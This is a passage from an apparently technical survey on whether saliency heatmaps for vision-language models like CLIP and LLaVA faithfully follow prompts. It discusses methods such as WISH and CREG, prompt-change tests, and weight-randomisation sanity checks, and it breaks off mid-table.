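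Most of this table doesn't test whether the maps change with the prompt, because each photograph has only one correct class name. But Zhao and colleagues also repeated the deletion and insertion tests using the class that CLIP predicted, which differs from the correct class only when CLIP was wrong. With this prompt, Grad-ECLIP's insertion score fell from 0.384 to 0.367 and its deletion score worsened from 0.246 to 0.254. The correct name therefore highlighted pixels that contributed more to the correct class, which is a small but real sign that the maps follow the prompt's content. M2IB, which compresses the image features while keeping them matched to the text, had the same two scores to three decimal places with either prompt. This suggests that its maps hardly depended on which class was named.

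In a user study, 34 people saw photographs, each with two captions, and guessed which caption CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without explanations and 80.0% with them. However, everyone did the version without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The explanations also highlighted words in the captions, and people may have learned more from the highlighted words than from the heatmaps.

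### Words that leave the map almost unchanged

A heatmap can look convincing even when the phrase describes something that isn't in the photograph. Zhao and colleagues tried "white horse" on a photograph of horses, none of them white, and the map highlighted the horses much as it did for "horse" alone. Across 60 photographs, adding a wrong adjective or verb to the noun left the map very similar to the map for the noun alone. CLIP's score also usually stayed close to its score for the noun.

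They conclude that CLIP handles a phrase by adding up its words. When an adjective and a noun both fitted the photograph, the sum of their separate maps had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the phrase's own map. Multiplying the two maps gave only 0.787, which counts against multiplication. But taking the brighter of the two maps at each point gave 0.962, so the heatmaps give little reason to prefer adding over that alternative.

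Some kinds of words work much better than others. Zhao and colleagues used 50 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, outlined the objects that each word described, and compared the outlines with the heatmaps. The average cosine was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for locations. The map for "small cube" was almost the same as for "cube", and "left red thing" gave nearly the same map as "red". (Spatial words need a more careful test than this one.)

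These levels are hard to interpret because the cosine also depends on how much of the picture the outlined objects cover. Even colours scored only 0.04 on correlation, another of the paper's measures. The contrast between "red" and "left" is more informative, since the same method on the same scenes found "red" much more easily than "left".

Heatmaps can also fail to follow number words. A study of counting in CLIP found that the original model's heatmap still highlighted all the objects when the prompt contained the wrong number.

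If CLIP ignores "left", a faithful map shouldn't change when someone adds "left" to the prompt, so an unchanged map doesn't necessarily mean the heatmap method failed. A wrong number is harder to judge, because even a model that counts correctly would need to use all five dogs in a picture to reject "three dogs". We have to check whether the score changed before deciding whether the map should have.

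### A heatmap for every generated word

Some models write text about an image instead of scoring a supplied text. They feed the image patches and the words written so far into a language model, which predicts the next word. The score to explain is then the logit of that word, so each word in a caption can have its own heatmap. The text also affects the attention, because the language model processes words and patches together.

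*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) builds these heatmaps from a small selection of attention heads. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and each computes its own weights for the patches and words it draws from. LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 heads, and most matter little for any given word.

WISH first estimates how much each head's use of the image supports the word. It applies the model's final readout to the layer that contains the head, which gives an early version of the word's logit. It then estimates how far this logit would fall if the head could no longer draw on the patches that support the word. Let A be the head's attention to each patch or earlier word, G the gradient of the logit with respect to that attention, and Ḡ the average of G weighted by A. The estimated fall from blocking a set of patches R is

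Σ_R A(G − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_R A)

For example, suppose a head gives attention of 0.4 to a patch of sheep, 0.1 to a patch of grass and 0.5 to an earlier word, with gradients of 3, 0 and 1 respectively. The attention-weighted average gradient is 1.7. The sheep patch's term is positive, 0.4 × (3 − 1.7) = 0.52, and the grass patch's is negative, so WISH blocks only the sheep. The estimate is 0.52 / 0.6, or about 0.87. Dividing by 0.6, the attention left after blocking, accounts for the head rescaling that attention to sum to 1.

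WISH then ranks the heads by this estimate and keeps those before the point where the curve of scores flattens. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. For each head it keeps, it takes the positive gradients at the patches and replaces each value with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which removes isolated bright spots. It then combines the heads' maps with a weighted median that favours the higher-ranked heads.

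The estimate closely matches the result of actually blocking each head. Wahba and colleagues compared the two in six models, and the median rank correlation was above 0.999 in every one. Blocking the selected heads from attending to the image also lowered the log-probability of the word by an average of 0.21 to 1.75, depending on the model and dataset. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04.

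The amount of attention a head gives to an object is a poor guide to whether the head matters. Wahba and colleagues used the object's true outline to find the 64 heads that gave the most attention to the named object, then built maps from those heads. These maps overlapped with the object by 16.7%, compared with 17.5% for maps from random heads and 36.7% for maps from the heads that WISH ranked highest.

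WISH did better than two earlier methods, TAM and DEX-AR, in 40 of 48 deletion and insertion comparisons. Some of its quality comes from cleaning up the maps with a median filter. Without the filter, the average overlap with the object fell from 36.6% to 28.7%. The brightest point is often in the wrong place. In a test on 150 photographs, it fell on the object for 76% and 83% of words in two models, but for only 22% to 39% in the other four. EAGLE, a method that repeatedly masks parts of the image and checks the prediction, did better on five of the six models but takes more than 2,000 times as long.

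The maps can still suggest why a caption is wrong. One model's caption was "four horses" for a picture of six. The WISH map for "four" was brightest where several horses overlapped and dim on one hidden behind a person. The model may have counted some overlapping horses as one and missed the hidden one. This is a single chosen example, and nobody checked the explanation by editing the image.

### Should "a" have a heatmap?

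In the caption "A woman … leads a horse", the WISH map for the first "A" highlights the woman and the map for the second "a" highlights the horse. In each case, the model has not yet written the noun. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding and think the model already relies on the object when it writes the article before the noun.

TAM (token activation map) is based on the opposite view. According to Wahba and colleagues, it comes with a measure that penalises any highlighting for function words, such as articles and prepositions, because these words don't refer to anything visible. TAM also subtracts the estimated influence of earlier words from each map, and its maps for function words are sometimes empty.

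Wahba and colleagues test their view by blanking out the brightest areas of the map for the "a" before "horse" and measuring how far the log-probability of "horse" falls. They repeat this with the maps for the other function words in the caption and subtract the average of those falls from the first. If the first fall is 1.2 and the average of the others is 0.5, the score is 0.7. A map that is identical for every word scores zero, because the same areas are blanked out each time. A second measure subtracts the map's average overlap with the other objects from its overlap with the object the word introduces.

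The results below are averages over six models, with 2,984 nouns from PASCAL VOC captions. Attention × gradient multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Method | Effect on the right noun | Extra overlap with the right object (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| DEX-AR | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| TAM | 0.16 | 1.05 |
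| WISH | 0.52 | 2.68 |

Every method scored above zero, even plain attention, so the effect doesn't depend on how WISH builds its maps. But the effect is small and varies between models. On LLaVA-1.5, WISH scored 0.19 in the first column, below plain attention at 0.26. The averages also give equal weight to four kinds of function word, including numerals. In "three children", the choice of "three" itself depends on the image, so the averages don't show how strong the effect is for "a".

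TAM's low scores don't settle the disagreement. When a map is empty, the test blanks out nothing and the map scores zero on both measures, so TAM's scores fall when it does what its designers intended. The two sides also disagree about what a heatmap is for. An empty map for "a" is reasonable if the map should show what the word refers to. But if it should show what affected the model's choice of that word, it should include the horse whenever the horse made "a" more likely.

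The tests don't quite establish that it did. The first measure tracks the probability of "horse", not of "a". Wahba and colleagues found that blanking out the highlighted areas lowers the probability of the function word, but they didn't compare this with blanking out another object. A more direct test would hide the horse and the woman separately and compare how much each lowers the probability of the "a" before "horse".

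## Which prompt changes make a fair test, and what does each result show?

To test whether a heatmap follows its prompt, we have to decide in advance how each change in wording should affect the heatmap. Our example is a photograph of a bare table with a red mug on the left, a lemon in the middle and a blue mug on the right. The table below shows what should happen to a map of the evidence for the text if the model interprets the words correctly and the map tracks content.

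| Change | Old prompt | New prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "a mug" | "a cup" | The map stays on the mugs |
| Another object | "a mug" | "a lemon" | The map moves to the lemon |
| Absent object | "a mug" | "a bicycle" | No confident peak |
| Meaningless text | "a mug" | "blick dorf" | No correct place, so any pattern is a baseline for the other maps |
| Changed attribute | "a red mug" | "a blue mug" | The map moves from the left mug to the right one |
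| Reversed relation | "a mug to the left of a lemon" | "a mug to the right of a lemon" | The lemon stays bright, and the other highlight moves from the left mug to the right one |
| Negation | "a table with a mug" | "a table with no mug" | The mugs change from evidence for the text to evidence against it |

The photograph has two mugs so that the attribute and relation changes have a correct answer. If it had only the red mug, "a blue mug" would still match that mug in part, and there would be no better match for the map to highlight. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) ran this kind of test with Grad-CAM on CLIP in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, using a picture that included a green circle and a red square. The map for "a green circle" highlighted the circle, while the map for "a green square" highlighted both shapes. They call this a binding failure, meaning that CLIP doesn't connect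 a colour with the shape that has it. But each shape matches half of the prompt "a green square", so the map may correctly show what raised the score.

Negation is the hardest change to grade. A map of absolute values can't show that the mugs are now evidence against the text. If the negated text is true, as in "a table with no bicycle", the evidence has no particular location, because confirming that something is absent requires scanning the entire image (*How and where does CLIP process negation?*, 2024). *What is Missing?* (2026) trained a small network to report whether a picture contained a green pixel. For the output that meant "no green pixel", Integrated Gradients highlighted only pixels of other colours, so the map didn't show that green mattered.

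### What an absent object should look like

Most software rescales each map to full brightness, so even a map whose values are all close to zero will have a bright peak. To judge the map for "a bicycle", one has to compare its raw values with those for "a mug". Simple gradient maps may also highlight parts of a picture without a bicycle, because they show where a small change would raise the "bicycle" score.

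Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, made two maps for each of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, one for the class in the photograph and one for an absent class. They then measured how well each map overlapped with the outlined object. A map for an absent class should overlap much less. With Grad-CAM on CLIP, the overlap score fell from 44.7% to 33.8% when the class was absent, but with CheferCAM, a method that combines attention with its gradients, it fell only from 48.7% to 44.9%.

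They blame the overlap between text embeddings. If a map is linear in the text embedding, the map for an absent class B contains a copy of the map for the class A that is present:

map for B = cos θ × map for A + map for the rest of B

Here θ is the angle between the two text embeddings. Bilgiç and colleagues measured cos θ for every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 class names and found an average of 0.59. Simple gradient maps meet the linearity condition before anyone takes absolute values, because all prompts share one Jacobian. But the last term can add to the copy or cancel it, so the formula alone doesn't predict that the mug will be bright in the map for "a bicycle".

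Bilgiç and colleagues call such a highlight a hallucination, but a faithful map should highlight the mug if it really raises CLIP's score for "a bicycle" above what an empty table would get. In that case, the error is in the score. Their remedy removes from the text embedding whatever it shares with a list of related concepts. This makes the maps more specific, but they explain the altered score rather than the one CLIP computed for the prompt.

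### An unchanged map may be correct

An unchanged map doesn't prove that the heatmap method ignores the text, because the model itself may ignore the word that changed, as with "left" in the Grad-ECLIP maps.

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP 494 pictures, each showing two fruits or vegetables side by side in their natural colours. CLIP had to complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. When a picture showed a single item, CLIP was right 92.9% of the time. With two items, it was right only 1.1% of the time and gave the other item's colour 93.2% of the time, for example calling a lemon purple when it was next to an eggplant.

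Yamada and colleagues call this the Concept Association Bias. They suggest that CLIP treats both the picture and the text as unordered bags of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour. "Purple" accounts for part of the eggplant, which the sentence would otherwise leave out, so it gives a better match than "yellow". If this is right, the bias should disappear when the colours are unnatural, because "green" doesn't suggest an eggplant. With unnatural colours, CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other item's colour 51.7% of the time, which is close to an even split.

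The bias persisted when Yamada and colleagues removed the rest of the sentence, leaving only the item and the colour, and when they changed it to nonsense such as "The color of [color] is [object]" or to the negated "The color of [object] is not [color]". The negated result is a problem only because CLIP preferred the same colour with and without "not". Purple is a correct answer to the negated sentence by itself, since a lemon is not purple.

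So adding "not" to this prompt is a poor test of a heatmap. If the word barely affects CLIP's score, the two maps should look nearly the same, and a sharp change would be suspicious. Both maps should probably highlight the eggplant, because it makes "purple" fit. But Yamada and colleagues measured which colour scored highest, not how much each score changed. Adding "not" could have lowered all five scores equally without changing their order, so anyone running this test on a heatmap would need to check the scores too.

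Other studies also find that CLIP largely ignores negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, CLIP got 82% right when the correct caption described what was in the picture and 3% when it described what was missing. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP typically gives "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" nearly identical embeddings, largely because its training captions rarely contained negation. A prompt affects CLIP's score only through the prompt's embedding, so two prompts with the same embedding produce the same simple gradient map.

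CLIP also does poorly when a caption swaps two objects' attributes. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested it on pictures with two captions each, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". On three sets of computer-generated scenes, CLIP chose the right caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

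Yet the embeddings do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read one object's attribute from a single embedding, and these were at least 95% accurate on image embeddings and at least 99% on text embeddings. CLIP's score, the dot product of the two embeddings, hardly uses this information. So if a map of the score stays the same when the colours in the prompt change, that doesn't show that the image encoder missed the colours.

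In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that better training can't fully solve the problem. They prove that if a model compares unit-length embeddings by their cosine, no arrangement of those embeddings can represent basic image content correctly and also handle attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. In their proof, the ideal embedding for a picture of two objects points along the sum of the objects' separate embeddings. If colours add up in the same way, a red mug with a blue bowl gets the same embedding as a blue mug with a red bowl. The real CLIP doesn't match this ideal exactly, since Koishigarina and colleagues could tell such scenes apart from its embeddings. They also improved its choice of captions with a linear adjustment to the text embeddings.

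### A changed map may reflect the wording

A change in the map isn't enough to show that the map depends on the prompt's content. Two prompts can mean the same thing and still have different embeddings, which can change the map.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (Deka, Sethi and Ali, 2026) studied how wording affects which person CLIP picks out in a photograph. It used 263 COCO photographs with at least one clearly detected person. The object detector DETR drew a box around each person, with an average of seven boxes per photograph. CLIP then compared each cropped box with a prompt and picked the most similar one. The boxes stayed the same for every prompt, so only the prompt could change which box CLIP picked.

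Two of the six prompts were fairly specific, "a woman" and "a boy with a hat". The other four were more general: "a person", "a human", "a pedestrian" and "people". On average, the six prompts selected 2.11 different boxes per photograph, and they selected at least two different boxes in more than 55% of photographs. "A person" and "a human" selected different boxes in 17% of photographs, compared with 46% for "a woman" and "a boy with a hat".

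The 2.11 figure overstates how much the wording matters, because the prompts aren't all paraphrases. Even a perfect system should choose different boxes for "a woman" and "a boy with a hat". The 17% figure is a better guide, but it isn't an error rate, because if a photograph shows seven people, each is a correct answer to both "a person" and "a human". A paraphrase test is fairer when only one object fits the prompt, or when a map may highlight all the objects that fit.

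Choosing only the top box also exaggerates small differences. Suppose two boxes score 0.271 and 0.270 for "a person", and 0.268 and 0.269 for "a human". The top box changes, although no score changes by more than 0.003. Deka and colleagues consider this the main cause of the disagreement. They found that similarity between the text embeddings explained only 34% of the variation in disagreement across the 15 pairs of prompts. "A person" and "a human" had a cosine of 0.94, but their top boxes were still sometimes on different people. The study used boxes, not heatmaps, but the pointing game has the same weakness because it uses only a map's highest point, so a fair comparison should use the whole map.

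In *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested paraphrases using Grad-CAM heatmaps on ALBEF, a model that processes image and text together in its later layers. In one photograph, the map for "frisbee" highlighted the frisbee, but the map for "disc" did not. The researchers argue that the two maps should be the same whether or not the model can locate the object, since both words refer to it. That is a reasonable goal for a model, but if ALBEF doesn't know that "disc" can mean a frisbee, a faithful map for "disc" should differ from the one for "frisbee".

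They then fine-tuned the model to produce similar maps for paraphrases, which raised its accuracy at locating phrases in the Flickr30k photographs by 4.69 percentage points, to 84.07%. The training objective needed an extra term to stop the model from making its maps agree simply by making them uniform or very faint. An edge detector also passes every paraphrase test, because it ignores the prompt, so a paraphrase is informative only alongside a prompt change that should move the map.

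### CREG: does the map follow the relation or the layout?

It is particularly easy to mistake a plausible map for a correct one when the prompt asks about a spatial relation. If we ask where the red mug is relative to the lemon and the map highlights the mug, the model may have used the relation, or it may just have found the object we named.

Tan, Feng and Du (2026), in *CREG*, propose a way to measure this. CREG (Compass Relational Evidence Graph) turns any attribution map into a direction:

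1. Place the origin at the centre of the reference object, here the lemon.
2. Divide the picture around it into eight sectors, like the points of a compass.
3. Add up the attribution in each sector, giving less weight to places far from the origin.
4. Take the direction of the sector with the largest total.

The error is the angle between this direction and the true direction to the target object. With 0° pointing right, the red mug is at 180°, so the error is 0° if the left sector has the largest total and 180° if the right sector does. Random directions would give an average error of 90°.

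Tan and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that gives written answers to questions about images. The task was to identify whether a target object was left of, right of, above or below a reference object. They used 300 photographs from COCO-Pairs, 296 from VG-Spatial and 240 from VSR. They also included a control that uses no model and spreads attribution evenly inside the target's box, with none elsewhere.

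| Source of the map | VSR | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's box only | 32.7° | 15.0° | 14.2° |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.1° | 49.4° | 49.2° |
| RISE | 62.0° | 56.9° | 47.1° |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1° | 53.5° | 54.8° |
| Attention rollout | 74.8° | 76.1° | 72.0° |
| Integrated Gradients (60 photographs per set) | 75.3° | 79.1° | 90.7° |
| Random map | 89.9° | 94.2° | 91.4° |

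A low error doesn't by itself show that a map follows the relation. The box control uses neither the question nor the meaning of "left", yet it reaches 15.0° on COCO-Pairs just by marking the target. That is close to the best possible result, because with eight sectors even a map with a single peak exactly on the target is off by about 11° on average. A map that marks the target only some of the time will still beat a random one. Transformer Attribution, a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout, could therefore score 49.4°, against 94.2° for random maps, without following the relation.

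Tan and colleagues therefore made changes that should affect a map of the relation more than a map of the layout. They kept the photograph and the question fixed and explained each of the four answers in turn. The compass direction matched the answer they were explaining 24.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the maps for opposite answers were almost identical. But a faithful map might not move here either. If the mug is to the left of the lemon, the evidence for "left" and the evidence against "right" are on the same two objects, so only the sign should change. The relation change in the table at the start of this section avoids this problem because reversing the relation picks out a different mug.

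They also swapped the two objects' roles in the question, which moved the compass direction by 98.5° on average, with a standard deviation of 52.7°. They take this as a sign that something in the map responds to the question, but two unrelated directions would differ by 90° on average, with a standard deviation of 52°. So although the swap changed the direction, there is little sign that the change was the right one.

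Another test moved the origin of the compass away from the reference object. If a map were organised around that object, measuring directions from somewhere else should increase the error. Instead, the average error on COCO-Pairs fell by 4.1° with random origins and by 9.1° with origins in the background. We would expect this from a map that mainly marks the target, since the target lies in the right direction from any starting point. A further test kept the target fixed and moved the reference object. The change in direction explained 1.3% of the variation in the compass readings, and the change in location explained 6.9%. Most of the variation came from differences between images.

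A fault in the compass doesn't seem to have caused these weak results. Tan and colleagues made artificial maps that mixed a bright spot on the target with a wedge pointing 90° away from it. When the wedge made up half the mixture, the compass followed it in 88% of cases. Maps with equal peaks on both objects had almost as low an error as maps that marked only the target, so the measure doesn't penalise a map for showing the reference object.

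The results are harder to interpret because the model often answered incorrectly. Qwen2-VL-7B was right only 55.4% of the time on VSR and 41.9% on VG-Spatial, where guessing would give 25%. If a model doesn't work out the relation, a faithful map has no relation to show. Three kinds of light fine-tuning raised accuracy on VSR to between 70.8% and 75.4%, but the error in direction also rose, from 61.1° to between 61.7° and 70.0°. Tan and colleagues conclude only that current attribution methods reveal little directional structure, and leave open whether the model represents directions internally.

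### Recording the score with the map

To judge a prompt change, we need both the map and a measure of whether the model responded to the change. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) recorded both in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*. Their method divides CLIP's score among pairs of one caption piece and one image patch, so they can measure how much the word "dog" and the patches showing the dog contribute together.

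One study replaced one object in a correct caption with a plausible but wrong one, then measured the change in the image-caption score and in the attribution linking that word to the original object's box. On a small hand-made set of COCO captions, the score and the attribution each fell in 95.2% of cases. On a second set, whose captions were generated from templates, the score fell in 89.1% of cases but the attribution in only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of the template cases, the score fell but the attribution didn't, which the attributions alone wouldn't have revealed. In those cases, either the drop in score came from other words or other parts of the image, or the attribution method failed to measure it.

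A changed or unchanged score can occur with a changed or unchanged map, and each combination suggests something different:

| | Map unchanged | Map changed |
|---|---|---|
| Score unchanged | The model probably ignores the new words. The map may be right, but the test can't show whether it tracks content. | After a switch to another object, this can be correct, because two objects can match their prompts equally well. After a paraphrase, it suggests that the map depends on wording or noise. |
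| Score changed | The map may have missed the reason for the change, or the same area may now count for more, for less or against the text. | The map may track content if it moved to the right place. After a paraphrase, the model itself may respond to the wording. |

An unchanged map can be correct even when the score changes. In CLIP, only the part of the text embedding perpendicular to the image embedding affects the simple gradient map. If the new text embedding differs from the old one only by pointing more towards the image embedding, the score rises but the map's pattern stays the same. A rise in similarity from 0.22 to 0.28 would make the map less than 2% fainter, and scaling it to full brightness would remove that difference.

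To examine why CLIP chose one caption over another, one should record the difference between the two captions' scores and compare it with the captions' difference map.

Several paraphrases of a prompt show how much the score varies when the meaning stays the same, and the effect of a change in meaning can be compared with that variation. If swapping "mug" for "cup" moves the similarity by 0.01, a shift of 0.005 after changing "red" to "blue" isn't good evidence that the model distinguishes the colours.

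## How can sensitivity to the input be separated from gradient artefacts?

We can separate sensitivity to the input from gradient artefacts by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the saliency map changes as it should. Changing only the prompt isn't enough, because the new map may just be a new pattern of noise. Each change in the table below exposes a different source of noise.

| What we change | What stays the same | What the comparison exposes |
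|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Image and network | Patterns that all prompts share, such as speckle from the shared Jacobian or a patch grid |
| The weights, by making them random | Image, prompt and architecture | Patterns that come from the architecture or the photograph and need no training |
| The training seed | Image, prompt, network design and training data | Accidents of one training run |
| Faint random noise in the image | Network, prompt and visible content | Sharp local jumps in the gradient |
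| The image content, for example by covering the dog | Network and prompt | Bright areas that hardly affect the score, and dark areas that do |

The method for drawing the map also has to stay the same, including the score, the treatment of signs, the smoothing and the brightness scale.

The seed comparison is the hardest to run on CLIP because few people can repeat its training. Separately trained versions usually differ in their training data too, so a difference between their maps has more than one possible cause.

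### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the weight test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomized its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same even when every weight was random.

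Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative, trained network | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Derivative, random network | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
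| Derivative times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.48 |
| Derivative times input, random | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.40 |

The derivatives are unrelated, but the absolute values of both products are large at the same two pixels. Similarly, Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers when they used signed values, but stayed well above zero when they used absolute values.

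The simple gradient can also trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one random 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. A pixel's derivative is the sum of the filter weights that multiply it at positions where the ReLU is active. In a plain area, the ReLUs are either all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same derivative. At an edge, only some are active, so the derivative changes and the edge appears in the map. The outline of a dog in a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about dogs, unless the outline disappears when the weights are random.

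They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. The Integrated Gradients map still showed the shape of the digit, so someone could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

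### Noise passes the weight test

A map passes the weight test if it changes when the network's weights change, and noise can easily do this. For example, a program that scrambled a network's weights into a picture of television static by a fixed rule would always give the same picture for the same network and a completely different one after any change to the weights. It would pass the test perfectly without explaining anything about the network.

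Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for SSIM (the structural similarity index), a common measure of how alike two maps are. SSIM compares the maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which is the best possible result on the test. The simple gradient may therefore do well partly because it is noisy.

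The test can also penalise a faithful map. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should stay dark in both maps. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated with their original values, so a faithful map of that network should stay partly the same.

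Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the weight test but clearly beat the simple gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on an occlusion test, which replaces highly ranked patches with blurred ones and measures how the prediction changes. So a method can find pixels that matter to a prediction even if its map hardly depends on the trained weights or the class. Most photographs show one main object, so a method that redraws the object's edges will often highlight useful pixels.

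### Averaging out the noise and measuring complexity

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the weight test in two ways. The first revision averages the maps from both the original and the randomised network over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This removes some of the advantage that noisy methods get. Gradient methods lost the most, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

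The second revision doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. Entropy is low when most values fall into one bin and high when they spread evenly. The score is the relative rise in entropy after every weight has become random. For example, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.94, and with four equal shares it is 1.39, a rise of 47%. Hedström and colleagues expect a rise because a random network's output contains less information, and a faithful map should reflect that.

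By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the simple gradient, reversing the original order. No method was best across all the networks and datasets, and randomly generated maps didn't always rank last. The measure also doesn't depend on location, so moving all of a map's bright pixels from the dog to the lawn wouldn't change its entropy.

Every method's maps changed at least somewhat when the weights became random, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass a yes-or-no version of the test. We should therefore use the test to reject maps that ignore the network, not to rank the rest. It is also better to randomise all the layers at once, or to start from the bottom, so that intact lower layers don't keep the maps alike.

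### The same checks on larger models

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, reran a weight test on networks of different sizes. They randomised the weights in ten layers chosen at random and measured the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. For simple gradient maps, the change was larger in ResNet-101 than in ResNet-18, and larger in DenseNet-201 than in DenseNet-121, even though ten layers are a much smaller share of the deeper networks. If deeper networks have noisier gradients, that alone would make their maps change more. Among vision transformers, though, the smaller model's gradient map changed more.

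The maps that passed this test were still poor at finding objects. Cedro and Chlebus used photographs of cats and dogs. For each photograph, they took as many of the map's highest-ranked pixels as the animal covered and measured what fraction fell on the animal. The animals filled 29.7% of the picture on average, so a random map would score about 0.30. The simple gradient scored 0.337 on ResNet-18 and 0.345 on ResNet-101, although both networks classified the photographs almost perfectly. A map can therefore depend strongly on the weights without highlighting the object, though the low scores don't prove the maps wrong, because the networks may have used the background.

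Across 11 models, five explanation methods and three sets of images, bigger networks didn't reliably give better-located maps. The largest model did significantly better in 11 of 90 comparisons of model size. Smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference.

Cedro and Chlebus also shuffled the pixels of each image, which destroys its content and should leave nothing sensible for the maps to show. By their measure, most of the gradient methods still showed little sensitivity to the shuffling.

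### Predicting the effect of a small edit

We have to edit the image to find out whether the highlighted pixels affect the score, because none of these comparisons shows that. Under the linear approximation, an edit δ should change the score by w · δ, where w is the list of derivatives. We can compare this prediction with the observed change, S(x + δ) − S(x).

Predicting how a change to a patch affects the score requires the signed derivatives, because a patch that looks bright in a map of absolute values can have almost no effect when all its pixels brighten or darken together. Suppose a patch has four pixels with derivatives of 3, −2, −2 and 1.5. Brightening all four by 0.01 raises the score by only 0.005, because the effects nearly cancel. Brightening the first and last pixels and darkening the other two by the same amount raises it by 0.085.

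It helps to try several strengths of the same edit. The numbers here are invented, for a patch that we gradually fade to grey:

| Strength of the fade | Predicted change in score | Observed change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0004 | −0.0004 |
| 10% | −0.0040 | −0.0031 |
| 100% | −0.0400 | −0.0060 |

Here the gradient accurately predicts the effect of fading the patch slightly, but overstates the effect of removing it by a factor of almost seven. Under saturation, the gradient would instead predict almost no change, but removing the patch would cause a large one.

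If the two columns disagree even for very faint edits, the map isn't the exact derivative of the score. We should expect this with Guided Backpropagation, which alters the backward pass, and with SmoothGrad, which differentiates a blurred score. The edits should still be strong enough that rounding errors don't hide the change in score. Agreement doesn't rule out every artefact, because the checkerboard from a strided convolution is part of the exact derivative. We can test for a checkerboard by shifting the photograph a pixel or two and checking whether the pattern moves with it.

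### Deletion, and images unlike any photograph

Most readers of a heatmap want to know whether the network needs a region at all, and larger edits come closer to answering that. Deletion tests address this question, but each removed pixel must be replaced with some other value. Møller and colleagues follow the usual practice of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion. The two tests therefore compare the photograph with different replacements, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

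A photograph full of grey or black holes is also unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was still there, so most of the original fall came from the images being unlike the training data.

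Their remedy is Remove and Retrain, a test like the one Kim and colleagues used for RectGrad. It removes a map's highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains new networks on what remains. The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, averaged over five networks. Lower accuracy is better. Food 101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds.

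| How the pixels were ranked | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
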